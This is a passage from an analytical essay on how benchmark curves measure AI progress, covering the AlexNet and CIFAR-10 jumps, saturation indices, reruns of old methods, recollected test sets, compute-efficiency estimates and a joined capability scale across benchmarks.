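After stretching, the curves for benchmarks A and B are identical, and both look like slow progress followed by a burst. But systems on B doubled their accuracy over eight years, while systems on A gained one percentage point in a year. If A has 1,000 test questions, the standard error of each score is almost a full point, so the whole gain on A could be due to chance.

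A fixed reference point would distinguish them. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* reproduces a chart that puts each benchmark's first result at −1 and human performance at 0. If people score 95% on both invented benchmarks, A climbs only from −1 to −0.8, while B climbs to about −0.27. This method requires measuring human performance, which nobody has done for most of the benchmarks on Papers with Code. AI Impacts avoids the problem by instead expressing a jump in years of earlier progress, which requires keeping the original dates.

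Stretching also doesn't correct for the choice of scale. If researchers halve the error rate every year, progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. But in percentage points, more than half of a five-year drop from 32% to 1% comes in the first year. The longer such progress continues, the more the stretched curve resembles early saturation. Some of the 378 curves in that group may show progress that would look steady on a logarithmic scale.

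The restored CIFAR-10 series, under the rule that allows any program, is a good test of the method. It has eight records over two and a half years, enough to qualify, and it contains a jump of 6.8 points in two months. Ott and colleagues picked out typical curves by measuring their distance from three ideal shapes: a straight line, a curve that rises at once and levels off, and a curve that stays low and shoots up at the end. The same comparison for CIFAR-10 gives these typical distances, on the scale from 0 to 1:

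| Ideal shape | Distance from the CIFAR-10 curve |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.11 |
| Early saturation | 0.47 |
| Late burst | 0.52 |

CIFAR-10 counts as steady growth by a wide margin. Its jump comes two thirds of the way through the period, so the curve crosses the straight line and is never more than a quarter of the chart's height away from it. The ideal burst makes half of its rise in the last 2% of the period. The steady group may therefore contain many curves with large jumps in the middle, so the size of the group is poor evidence that progress was gradual.

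The end of a curve can affect its class as much as the middle. The curves of Ott and colleagues seem to stop at their last record. Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 90% in one year, ten points every three months, and then nobody improves on it for four years. If the curve stops at 90%, it is a straight line. If someone then reports 90.1%, the curve gains four flat years and moves to the early saturation group, because it now gets almost to the top in the first fifth of its length.

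*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which measures how often leading AI companies set records, makes this choice openly by cutting three older language benchmarks off at their last record. That is sensible for measuring the pace of records while companies were still competing, but it would hide any plateau that followed.

### Relative improvement and the missing years

For a separate set of charts, which map when each kind of task made its gains, Ott and colleagues calculated the relative improvement of each record:

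r = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} the record before it, A the first result on the benchmark and M the last and best one. A value of 0.4 means the record accounted for 40% of all the progress on that benchmark. The values for each benchmark add up to 1, and the first result has no value because there is no earlier result to compare it with.

The choice of starting date can therefore make a jump disappear. The table applies the formula to the winning ImageNet error rates, first for a series starting in 2010 and then for one starting with AlexNet.

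| Year | Winning error | r, starting in 2010 | r, starting in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 0.10 | |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 0.38 | none |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 0.13 | 0.24 |

AlexNet accounted for almost twice as much progress as any other winner in the longer series. The shorter series starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out that gain, and the three steps that follow are fairly even.

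The Papers with Code data are closer to the shorter series. They nominally go back to 2008, but on the computer vision map, continuous progress in image classification begins only in 2013. It is therefore reasonable to describe ImageNet progress after AlexNet as steady growth, but that description doesn't tell us whether AlexNet itself was a jump.

The same limit applies to the whole collection. Few of its benchmarks have five records from before 2013, and most of the later benchmarks appeared after neural networks had taken over, so their curves mainly compare one neural network with another. Even a perfect sorting of these curves could describe only how neural networks improved after that point, not how they came to lead the field.

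The later years of the maps also need careful reading. In language processing, relative improvements were modest until large ones clustered around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems were improving quickly then, on benchmarks that still had headroom. This is plausible, but the cluster could also come from the many new benchmarks launched at the time, because new benchmarks tend to have short curves. The average relative improvement is 0.5 on a curve with three records and 0.1 on a curve with eleven. Many new short curves would therefore produce a cluster of large relative improvements even if systems were getting better at a constant pace.

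Missing data probably add to the bursts too, since Papers with Code had only about a third of the records. Ott and colleagues say their analysis mainly studies how researchers use benchmarks rather than how capable AI had become.

### Who sets the records

Curves also depend on who is competing. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) studied a much smaller but denser sample from Papers with Code, with around 2,000 results across 25 benchmarks, or about 80 per benchmark. They linked the results through the papers that reported them and grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on more than co-authorship.

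Communities that mixed universities with companies, drew on several institutions and kept working on a benchmark were more likely to beat the record. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), a European Commission summary of the study, adds that including a company such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook raised a community's chances. Persistence may help partly simply because a group that enters twenty systems has more chances of a record than one that enters a single system.

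The early records fit this picture only in part. Cireşan and colleagues were persistent, setting one MNIST record after another, but AlexNet came from three people at a university. Companies became heavily involved later and brought more money and more attempts, which alone could make a curve smoother after 2012 than before. This is only a possible explanation, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending their results beyond their 25 benchmarks.

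AI Watch also notes that very quick progress may mean researchers are fitting their systems to the benchmark. In any of the three groups, such a burst would look the same as one caused by a better idea.

### Ceilings and stagnation

A flat stretch is harder to interpret than a burst. Ott and colleagues give three possible causes: nobody knows how to do better, nobody is trying, or the benchmark has no room left for better results. In the last two cases, the curve is weak evidence of whether methods were still improving.

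Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, try to define the last case precisely. They call a benchmark saturated if its top systems are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum possible. If the top systems are indistinguishable but score far below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new method could raise scores again.

They tested 60 text benchmarks for language models with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅:

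S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / E]²), where E² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

E is roughly the standard error of the gap between the two scores, and n is the number of test questions. Akhtar and colleagues use √n instead of n so that the few very large benchmarks don't all look unsaturated. The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are bunched together. They call an index of at least 0.7 high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

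The index does not separate a ceiling from stagnation, although the definition does. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the index is 0.70 if the top scores run from 93% to 95%, but 0.92 if they run from 40% to 42%, even though the best system then still fails more than half the questions. Akhtar and colleagues recognise that high values can occur at low scores and should then count as stagnation. But they use the best score so far in place of the ceiling, and the top systems are always close to that score.

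The results also depend heavily on the choice of √n. Replacing it with n lowers the 0.70 in the example to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change, only 18% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category on a five-level scale from very low to very high, although the ranking remained similar. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count of 29.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, shows why the distinction is useful. It is one of the three benchmarks that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cuts off at the last record, yet Akhtar and colleagues list it as unsaturated. If both are right, its curve flattened before the benchmark was saturated, and companies may have moved on to other tests.

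If a record starts rising again after a flat stretch, the benchmark cannot have been at its ceiling. The 241 curves with a late burst were therefore not saturated while they were flat, unless the burst came from errors or cheating. The 378 curves that levelled off are more ambiguous, since the data ended in 2021 and a better method may still have been able to raise some of them.

MNIST would have misled people in this way. By 2007 the five best error rates ran from 0.39% to 0.54%, giving an index of 0.98, yet the record fell to 0.23% over the next five years. If the formula uses the number of test digits, 10,000, instead of its square root, the index for 2007 is only 0.09, so we can't tell from the formula whether the benchmark was finished. A more direct check would have been to count how many of the 39 digits that the best system got wrong a person could read.

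## Making results from different years comparable

Counting the digits that a person could read would show how much systems could still improve on MNIST, but not whether results from 1998 and 2012 are comparable. The later system's designers had faster computers, knew more techniques and had seen many more scores on the same test set. On other benchmarks, the images changed too. Researchers can correct for some of these differences by scoring all systems on the same images, rerunning the old systems, testing them on new images, or measuring something other than accuracy.

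### One test set for every year

Up to 2008, the organisers of PASCAL VOC released a new set of pictures each year, so a higher score could mean better systems or easier pictures. From 2009 they kept the old pictures and added new ones, so each year's entrants labelled the 2009 test pictures. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues used those answers to score every entry from 2009 to 2012 on the same test.

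The best classification score rose between 2009 and 2012 for all twenty kinds of object, and detection improved for most. In segmentation, where a system assigns each pixel to an object, the top accuracy rose significantly every year. Engineered methods were therefore still improving on photographs just before neural networks replaced them, whereas on MNIST they had stopped improving by 2007.

The training data also grew, from 7,054 pictures in 2009 to 10,103 in 2010 and 11,540 in 2011. For classification and detection it stayed the same in 2012, so the cleanest comparison is between 2011 and 2012. The 2012 classification winner beat the 2011 winning entries on every kind of object except potted plants. In segmentation the winning score rose four points, but there were about 30% more training pictures, which Everingham and colleagues think may explain part of the gain.

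The organisers kept each entrant's answers as well as the scores. They changed the formula for average precision in 2010, but anyone who has the answers can apply one formula to all the years. The organisers could also use the answers to combine entries. A program that learned how much weight to give each 2012 classification entry beat the best single entry on 17 of the twenty kinds of object, and by 3.6 points on average across all twenty. The program had an unfair advantage because it learned from test labels that the entrants never saw. Even so, the 2012 record was probably lower than existing methods could have achieved in combination, so someone could have produced a jump by combining them, without a new idea.

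Researchers may tune their systems to a shared test set. The labels for the 2007 pictures were public, and the organisers saw some evidence that researchers were using them to choose settings and then reporting the best result. This is a reason for caution about Benenson's long series of results on those pictures. Grace raises the same worry about SAT contests, which publish their problems and later reuse some of them. For one class of SAT problems, the organisers avoid this by generating new problems at random from the same distribution. The new problems are as hard as the old ones and solvers can't have been tuned to them, but nobody has a way to do this for photographs.

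The contest ended in 2012, just before researchers used neural networks to get much better scores on its pictures. Those later scores are hard to compare with the contest's because the researchers had first trained the networks on ImageNet, which has many times more labelled pictures.

### Running old methods again

Grace suggested in 2013 that researchers run historical algorithms on modern hardware to help separate progress in software from progress in hardware. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, did something similar with a neural network that LeCun and his colleagues had built in 1989 to read handwritten zip codes. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 digits. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

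He first followed the original paper as closely as he could, then added modern techniques one after another without making the network larger.

| Version (each keeps the changes above it) | Test digits wrong, of 2,007 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 102 | 5.0% |
| Rerun, 2022 | 82 | 4.1% |
| Modern way of measuring error during training | 87 | 4.4% |
| Modern method of adjusting the weights | 72 | 3.6% |
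| Shifted copies of the training digits | 43 | 2.2% |
| Dropout (switching off random units in training) and simpler units | 32 | 1.6% |

The modern techniques removed about 60% of the rerun's errors but required almost four times as much training, which would have taken about twelve days in 1989. Training on seven times as many digits reduced the unmodified network's error to 2.7%, and adding all the modern techniques reduced it to about 1.25%. Karpathy thought further gains would need a larger network, and so a faster computer than anyone had in 1989.

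This supports the view that neural networks had a lot of unused potential long before 2012. It doesn't show that researchers in 1989 could have reached 1.6%, because they would have had to invent dropout first. Rerunning a method with its original recipe estimates how good it was at the time, while modern tuning estimates how good its design could have been. Mixing the two kinds of result on one curve would make some early methods look better than they were, because their results would depend on knowledge nobody had then.

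Even the faithful version was not exact. Karpathy believed the original digits were lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size. He also had to guess some settings, including how two of the layers were connected, because the 1989 paper did not explain them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that the postal service's digits were a fair bit harder than MNIST's, and that people cannot read some of them at all. Easier digits may therefore account for much of the fall in error from 5.0% to 4.1%, a difference of only about two standard errors. The exercise is now small enough for a class, so anyone can check the rest of it. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapts it into teaching notebooks.

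Reruns of engineered methods matter more to the dispute, because they can show whether poor tuning exaggerated the jump in 2012. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wrote their own versions of the best methods from before convolutional networks. For CIFAR-10 this was a random-features method, which describes each picture by a very large number of randomly chosen measurements and trains only a simple classifier on them.

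Recht and colleagues' version of the random-features system got 85.6% on the original CIFAR-10 test set, well above the 82% record of December 2011. *cuda-convnet*, the neural network program that Krizhevsky released in 2011, got 88.5% in the same study, close to the 89% on his code page. The neural network led by 2.9 points in this rerun, whereas the published record had jumped by 6.8 points in February 2012. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method, because the random-features system appears to have used altered copies of the training pictures and about 256,000 features, which may have been impractical in 2011, and Recht and colleagues did not retune the neural network with later techniques. But the result suggests that much of the CIFAR-10 jump came from differences in how much computing and data alteration people applied to each kind of method.

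When Recht and colleagues reran Fisher vectors, the engineered method that Oxford used in 2012, on ImageNet, they got a top-5 accuracy 17% below the published one. They could find no public code that matched the original. If 17% means percentage points, the rerun's top-5 error was roughly 43%, and treating it as the state of engineered methods in 2012 would put AlexNet's lead at about 27 points instead of ten. Recht and colleagues warn against treating their version as an exact reproduction.

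Rerunning an old method with modern settings can also make it look worse than it was. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) tried to reproduce the 1.6% error that LeCun and his colleagues had reported in 1998 for a plain neural network on MNIST. They succeeded only when they updated the network's weights after every five digits or fewer. Practitioners now usually process many more examples per update, so a rerun with today's usual settings would have overstated the old network's error.

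Gundlach and colleagues, for example, recently reran the LSTM, an older kind of network for text, to compare it with the Transformer. They followed a 2017 study of how to tune LSTMs and used the same method to search for good learning rates for both networks. But they switched off dropout, which earlier LSTM researchers had relied on, because it hurt performance on their much larger collection of text. They also left out improved LSTMs that appeared later. These choices are sensible, but the measured progress depends on which version of an old method researchers rerun, and a stronger version would shrink it.

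### Old systems on new pictures

MNIST is unusually useful for checking how much of a fall in the record error rate reflects tuning to the test set. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost.

Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing MNIST test digits from the larger government collection that MNIST came from. The published description of MNIST left out most details of the cropping and resizing, so they adjusted their procedure until the training pictures it produced closely matched the originals. No pixel differed by more than three shades of grey out of 255, except in a few pictures that were shifted by one pixel. They then trained a range of methods on MNIST's usual training set and tested them on both the standard test digits and the reconstructed ones.

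| Method | Error on the usual 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Plain neural network | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 (1998 convolutional network) | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best system tested (three networks combined) | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every method did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the order hardly changed. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places in this table, and the gaps between them are well within the margin of error. If the system with the record error of 0.21% followed the same pattern as the best system here, its error on new digits would be nearer 0.3%.

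Yadav and Bottou conclude that overuse has damaged the test set, though far less than people feared. Even this may overstate the damage. The nearest-neighbours method gives each digit the label of the most similar training digits, and its main setting is how many of them to consult. That leaves little to overfit, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points. The rise is within the margin of error, but it suggests that the usual 10,000 digits may be a slightly easy sample.

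Their explanation for the stable order is that all the systems face the same digits, so a comparison depends only on the digits that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that *a* digits fool only the older system and *b* digits fool only the newer one. The newer system is better, with 95% confidence, if

a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b).

One neural network got 35 MNIST digits wrong in 2010, and another got 23 wrong in 2012. This improvement of 12 passes the test if the two systems had at least five errors in common, which they almost certainly did, because some MNIST digits are badly written. But the trackers don't record which digits each system missed, so they can't be used to run this test on the whole curve.

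Photograph benchmarks had no lost test set to recover, so researchers had to collect new pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and found that accuracy fell by 4–10% for a broad range of neural networks. In 2019 they tested more systems and added ImageNet. They drew pictures from the same sources as the original makers and followed the original labelling instructions, which gave them 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet figures below are for top-1 accuracy, which counts only a system's first guess.

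| Benchmark | System | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | *cuda-convnet* | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best system tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (the weak rerun) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best on the original pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% |

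Such a drop can have three causes:

drop = tuning to the old test set + harder new pictures + chance.

Chance is too small, at about one percentage point either way. Tuning would mainly have helped later systems, whose designers had seen the most scores, so their accuracy should have fallen furthest. It fell the least. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new pictures is close to

new = 1.69 × old − 72.7%,

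so each point gained on the original test set was worth 1.69 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth 1.11 points. That leaves harder pictures as the main cause, and Recht and colleagues could almost exactly recover the original ImageNet scores by choosing the easiest of their candidate pictures.

Applying the formula to the early CIFAR-10 record turns the February 2012 jump from 82.0% to 88.79% into one from about 66% to 77%. But the earlier progress grows by the same factor, so on the raw scale the jump is still 2.8 years ahead of the trend since August 2010. On the logarithm of the error it is 3.7 years ahead instead of 3.8, and on the reciprocal of the error 4.9 instead of 5.3. These numbers are approximate because the early records lie slightly below the range of scores the formula is based on, but overfitting seems to have contributed very little to the jump.

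Absolute scores are much less reliable. The best system's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% on the original ImageNet test set to 90% on the new one, roughly the level of the 2013 contest winner. A subtle difference in how people selected the pictures lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of research had raised it. This is a strong argument against joining results from different test sets into one curve, even when the same people made both sets with the same instructions.

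### Measuring computation instead of accuracy

Accuracy also doesn't show how much computation training took. Hernandez and Brown therefore fixed the accuracy and measured the computation needed to reach it. They chose 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, the level of their own copy of AlexNet, and trained newer networks until each reached it. They calculated each network's training computation by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through the set.

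| Network | Fewer passes | Fewer operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per pass than AlexNet but learned so much faster that it needed less computation overall. Over the seven years, the computation needed halved about every 16 months.

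The 44-fold saving is sensitive to details that have little to do with progress. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and the saving would have been 30-fold if its creators had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' learning rates fall smoothly instead of in steps, which often increased the measured saving two- to fourfold without much effect on final accuracy. The choice of target accuracy mattered less than they had expected, since the halving time was 17 months for a higher target.

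Measuring cost in a different unit can give a very different rate of progress. In a contest to reach that higher accuracy as cheaply as possible, the price fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in under a year, a factor of 184. The drop came partly from cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips, so it doesn't measure improvement in algorithms alone.

The method cannot measure how much AlexNet itself improved efficiency. The first system to reach an accuracy has no earlier system to be compared with, so AlexNet counts as 1 by definition. Hernandez and Brown think that AlexNet was a large gain in efficiency, and that first achievements in general might be worth a factor of 100 or more. Measuring AlexNet's gain would require scaling up the engineered methods of 2012 until they matched it. Nobody has published an engineered system that gets close, and the Fisher-vector rerun could not even match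 the original.

Newer work on language models casts doubt on whether a single number can describe an efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern Transformer to measure how much each contributed, and could account for less than a factor of 10. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined saving was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM.

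Most of the remainder seems to depend on scale. At the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of about 3,360, of which the change from LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352. As a simpler example, suppose a new method needs only the square root of the computation an old one does. It saves a factor of 10 on a task where the old method needs 100 units, and a factor of 100 where the old method needs 10,000. Progress measured against the old method therefore looks fast as the amount of computation grows, even though progress measured against the new method is zero throughout.

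*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another reason for it. Because budgets were growing, researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale and neglected ones that would have helped small systems. Progress at small scale would then have been slow because of what researchers chose to work on, even though more was possible. The evidence for the largest savings is also indirect, since Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of at most 29 million weights and extrapolated from there.

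If the same is true of images, the size of the jump in 2012 depends on the benchmark. Convolutional networks might have had a small advantage over engineered methods on CIFAR-10 and a large one on ImageNet, which has a far bigger training set, even though the underlying idea was the same. The reruns by Recht and colleagues fit this, with a gap of 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on ImageNet, but their weak Fisher-vector system inflates the ImageNet gap.

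### Joining short-lived benchmarks

Modern benchmarks often become too easy within months, so none of them lasts long enough to give a long curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joins many short curves into one. It gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

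score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Models far below that level score close to zero and models far above it score close to 100%, so a single benchmark can compare models only in the middle of its range.

This invented example has two tests. The scale needs a reference point, so we set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

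| System | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| O (oldest) | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| P | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R (newest) | not tested | 73% | 4 |

The capabilities of O, P and Q come directly from their scores on the easy test. P and Q also took the hard test, and their scores on it fit a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. R scored 73% on the hard test, which implies a capability of 4. O and R are therefore four units apart on the same scale, even though they never took the same test.

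The estimate depends heavily on P and Q. If Q had scored 20% on the hard test instead of 27%, the estimated slope would be lower and R's estimated capability would be about 5.9. That seven-point change in one old score would increase the apparent progress from O to R by almost half. More shared systems make the estimate steadier, and the real scale includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. It covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

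On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers fix the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5's capability of 2.65 is therefore how far it sits above WinoGrande's difficulty, and it makes no sense to call GPT-5 twice as capable as a model at 1.3.

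Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't affect how many years a model is ahead of trend, because the earlier progress shifts or stretches too. The objection is more serious if we replace every capability C with e^C and rewrite the formula to match. All the predicted scores stay the same, but steady progress of 0.55 units a year becomes exponential growth, and we can't tell from the scores alone which description is right. Choosing between an error rate and its logarithm presents the same problem. For a single benchmark, the joined scale amounts to using the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On that measure, AlexNet was 3.6 years ahead of its two-contest trend, compared with 2.9 years for raw error and 4.0 years for its logarithm.

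A partial answer is to relate the scale to a quantity that has a unit, such as time. The researchers compared their capability estimates with METR's estimates of how long a task, in human working time, each model can complete. The logarithm of task length rose almost linearly with capability (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), and an increase of 0.55 units corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long. They call this interpretation fairly speculative. It also covers only recent models, and no one measured image classifiers this way in 2012.

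The joined scale also allows a test for acceleration. A program fits two straight lines to the best models' capabilities, chooses the date where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On invented data, the program usually detected a real doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there was none. Epoch AI's plain-language summary presents the quick detection as a possible early warning but doesn't mention the false alarms.

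On real data, the test found a break around April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of two. The acceleration may well be real, since METR's task lengths also seem to have grown faster from 2024, but the test alone would be weak evidence for it even if the factor had been slightly above two.

### What a scale for 1998–2012 would need

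A joined scale could in principle provide a trend that starts long before 2010, which ImageNet lacks. Each early benchmark would add two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, and each method would add one, its capability. A method with a single score can't help connect benchmarks, because that score only determines the method's own capability. If the scale joins MNIST, CIFAR-10, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, and one of them is fixed as the starting point, the other three have six unknowns. Solving for these takes at least six methods scored on two benchmarks each, with at least two methods connecting each new benchmark to the rest. Averaging out errors like Q's would take several times as many.

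The surviving tables list many methods tested on one benchmark but far too few tested on several. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reprints the MNIST leaderboard as of 2 February 1999, which is valuable for the early MNIST curve but has no scores on other benchmarks. The most useful connections between benchmarks would be old methods that did poorly on a new benchmark, but the trackers mostly list results near the record.

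Some methods link benchmarks because they were tested on more than one. Cireşan and colleagues tested one design on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, toys and Chinese characters. Krizhevsky's networks connect CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, and Fisher vectors could connect ImageNet with PASCAL VOC. But these are mainly the winners of 2012, with little from the ten years before.

MNIST would be a poor anchor in any case, because its best scores are so close to perfect. At an error of 0.23%, getting five more digits right or wrong by chance moves a system by 0.2 on the joined scale, assuming a slope of 1. On ImageNet in 2011, chance moved the winner by less than 0.01.

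Two differences between the periods would remain even with complete tables. A modern language model can take all 38 tests as it is, whereas an early image classifier had to be trained again for each dataset. A capability score for an early classifier would therefore describe a recipe, and the recipe usually changed between datasets. It is also harder to defend summing up an engineered system with one number, because people designed many of these systems for a single task. The 2007 deformation method was the best engineered system on MNIST, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how well it would recognise a leopard.

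Rerunning old methods could supply the missing links more easily than searching more old papers. Training six methods from different years on all four benchmarks would give 24 scores for estimating 12 unknowns. Most of the neural methods would be easy to rerun, since Karpathy's rerun took 90 seconds and *cuda-convnet* still works. The engineered methods would need people who remember how to tune them, and for Fisher vectors the first task would be to find the missing 17 points.
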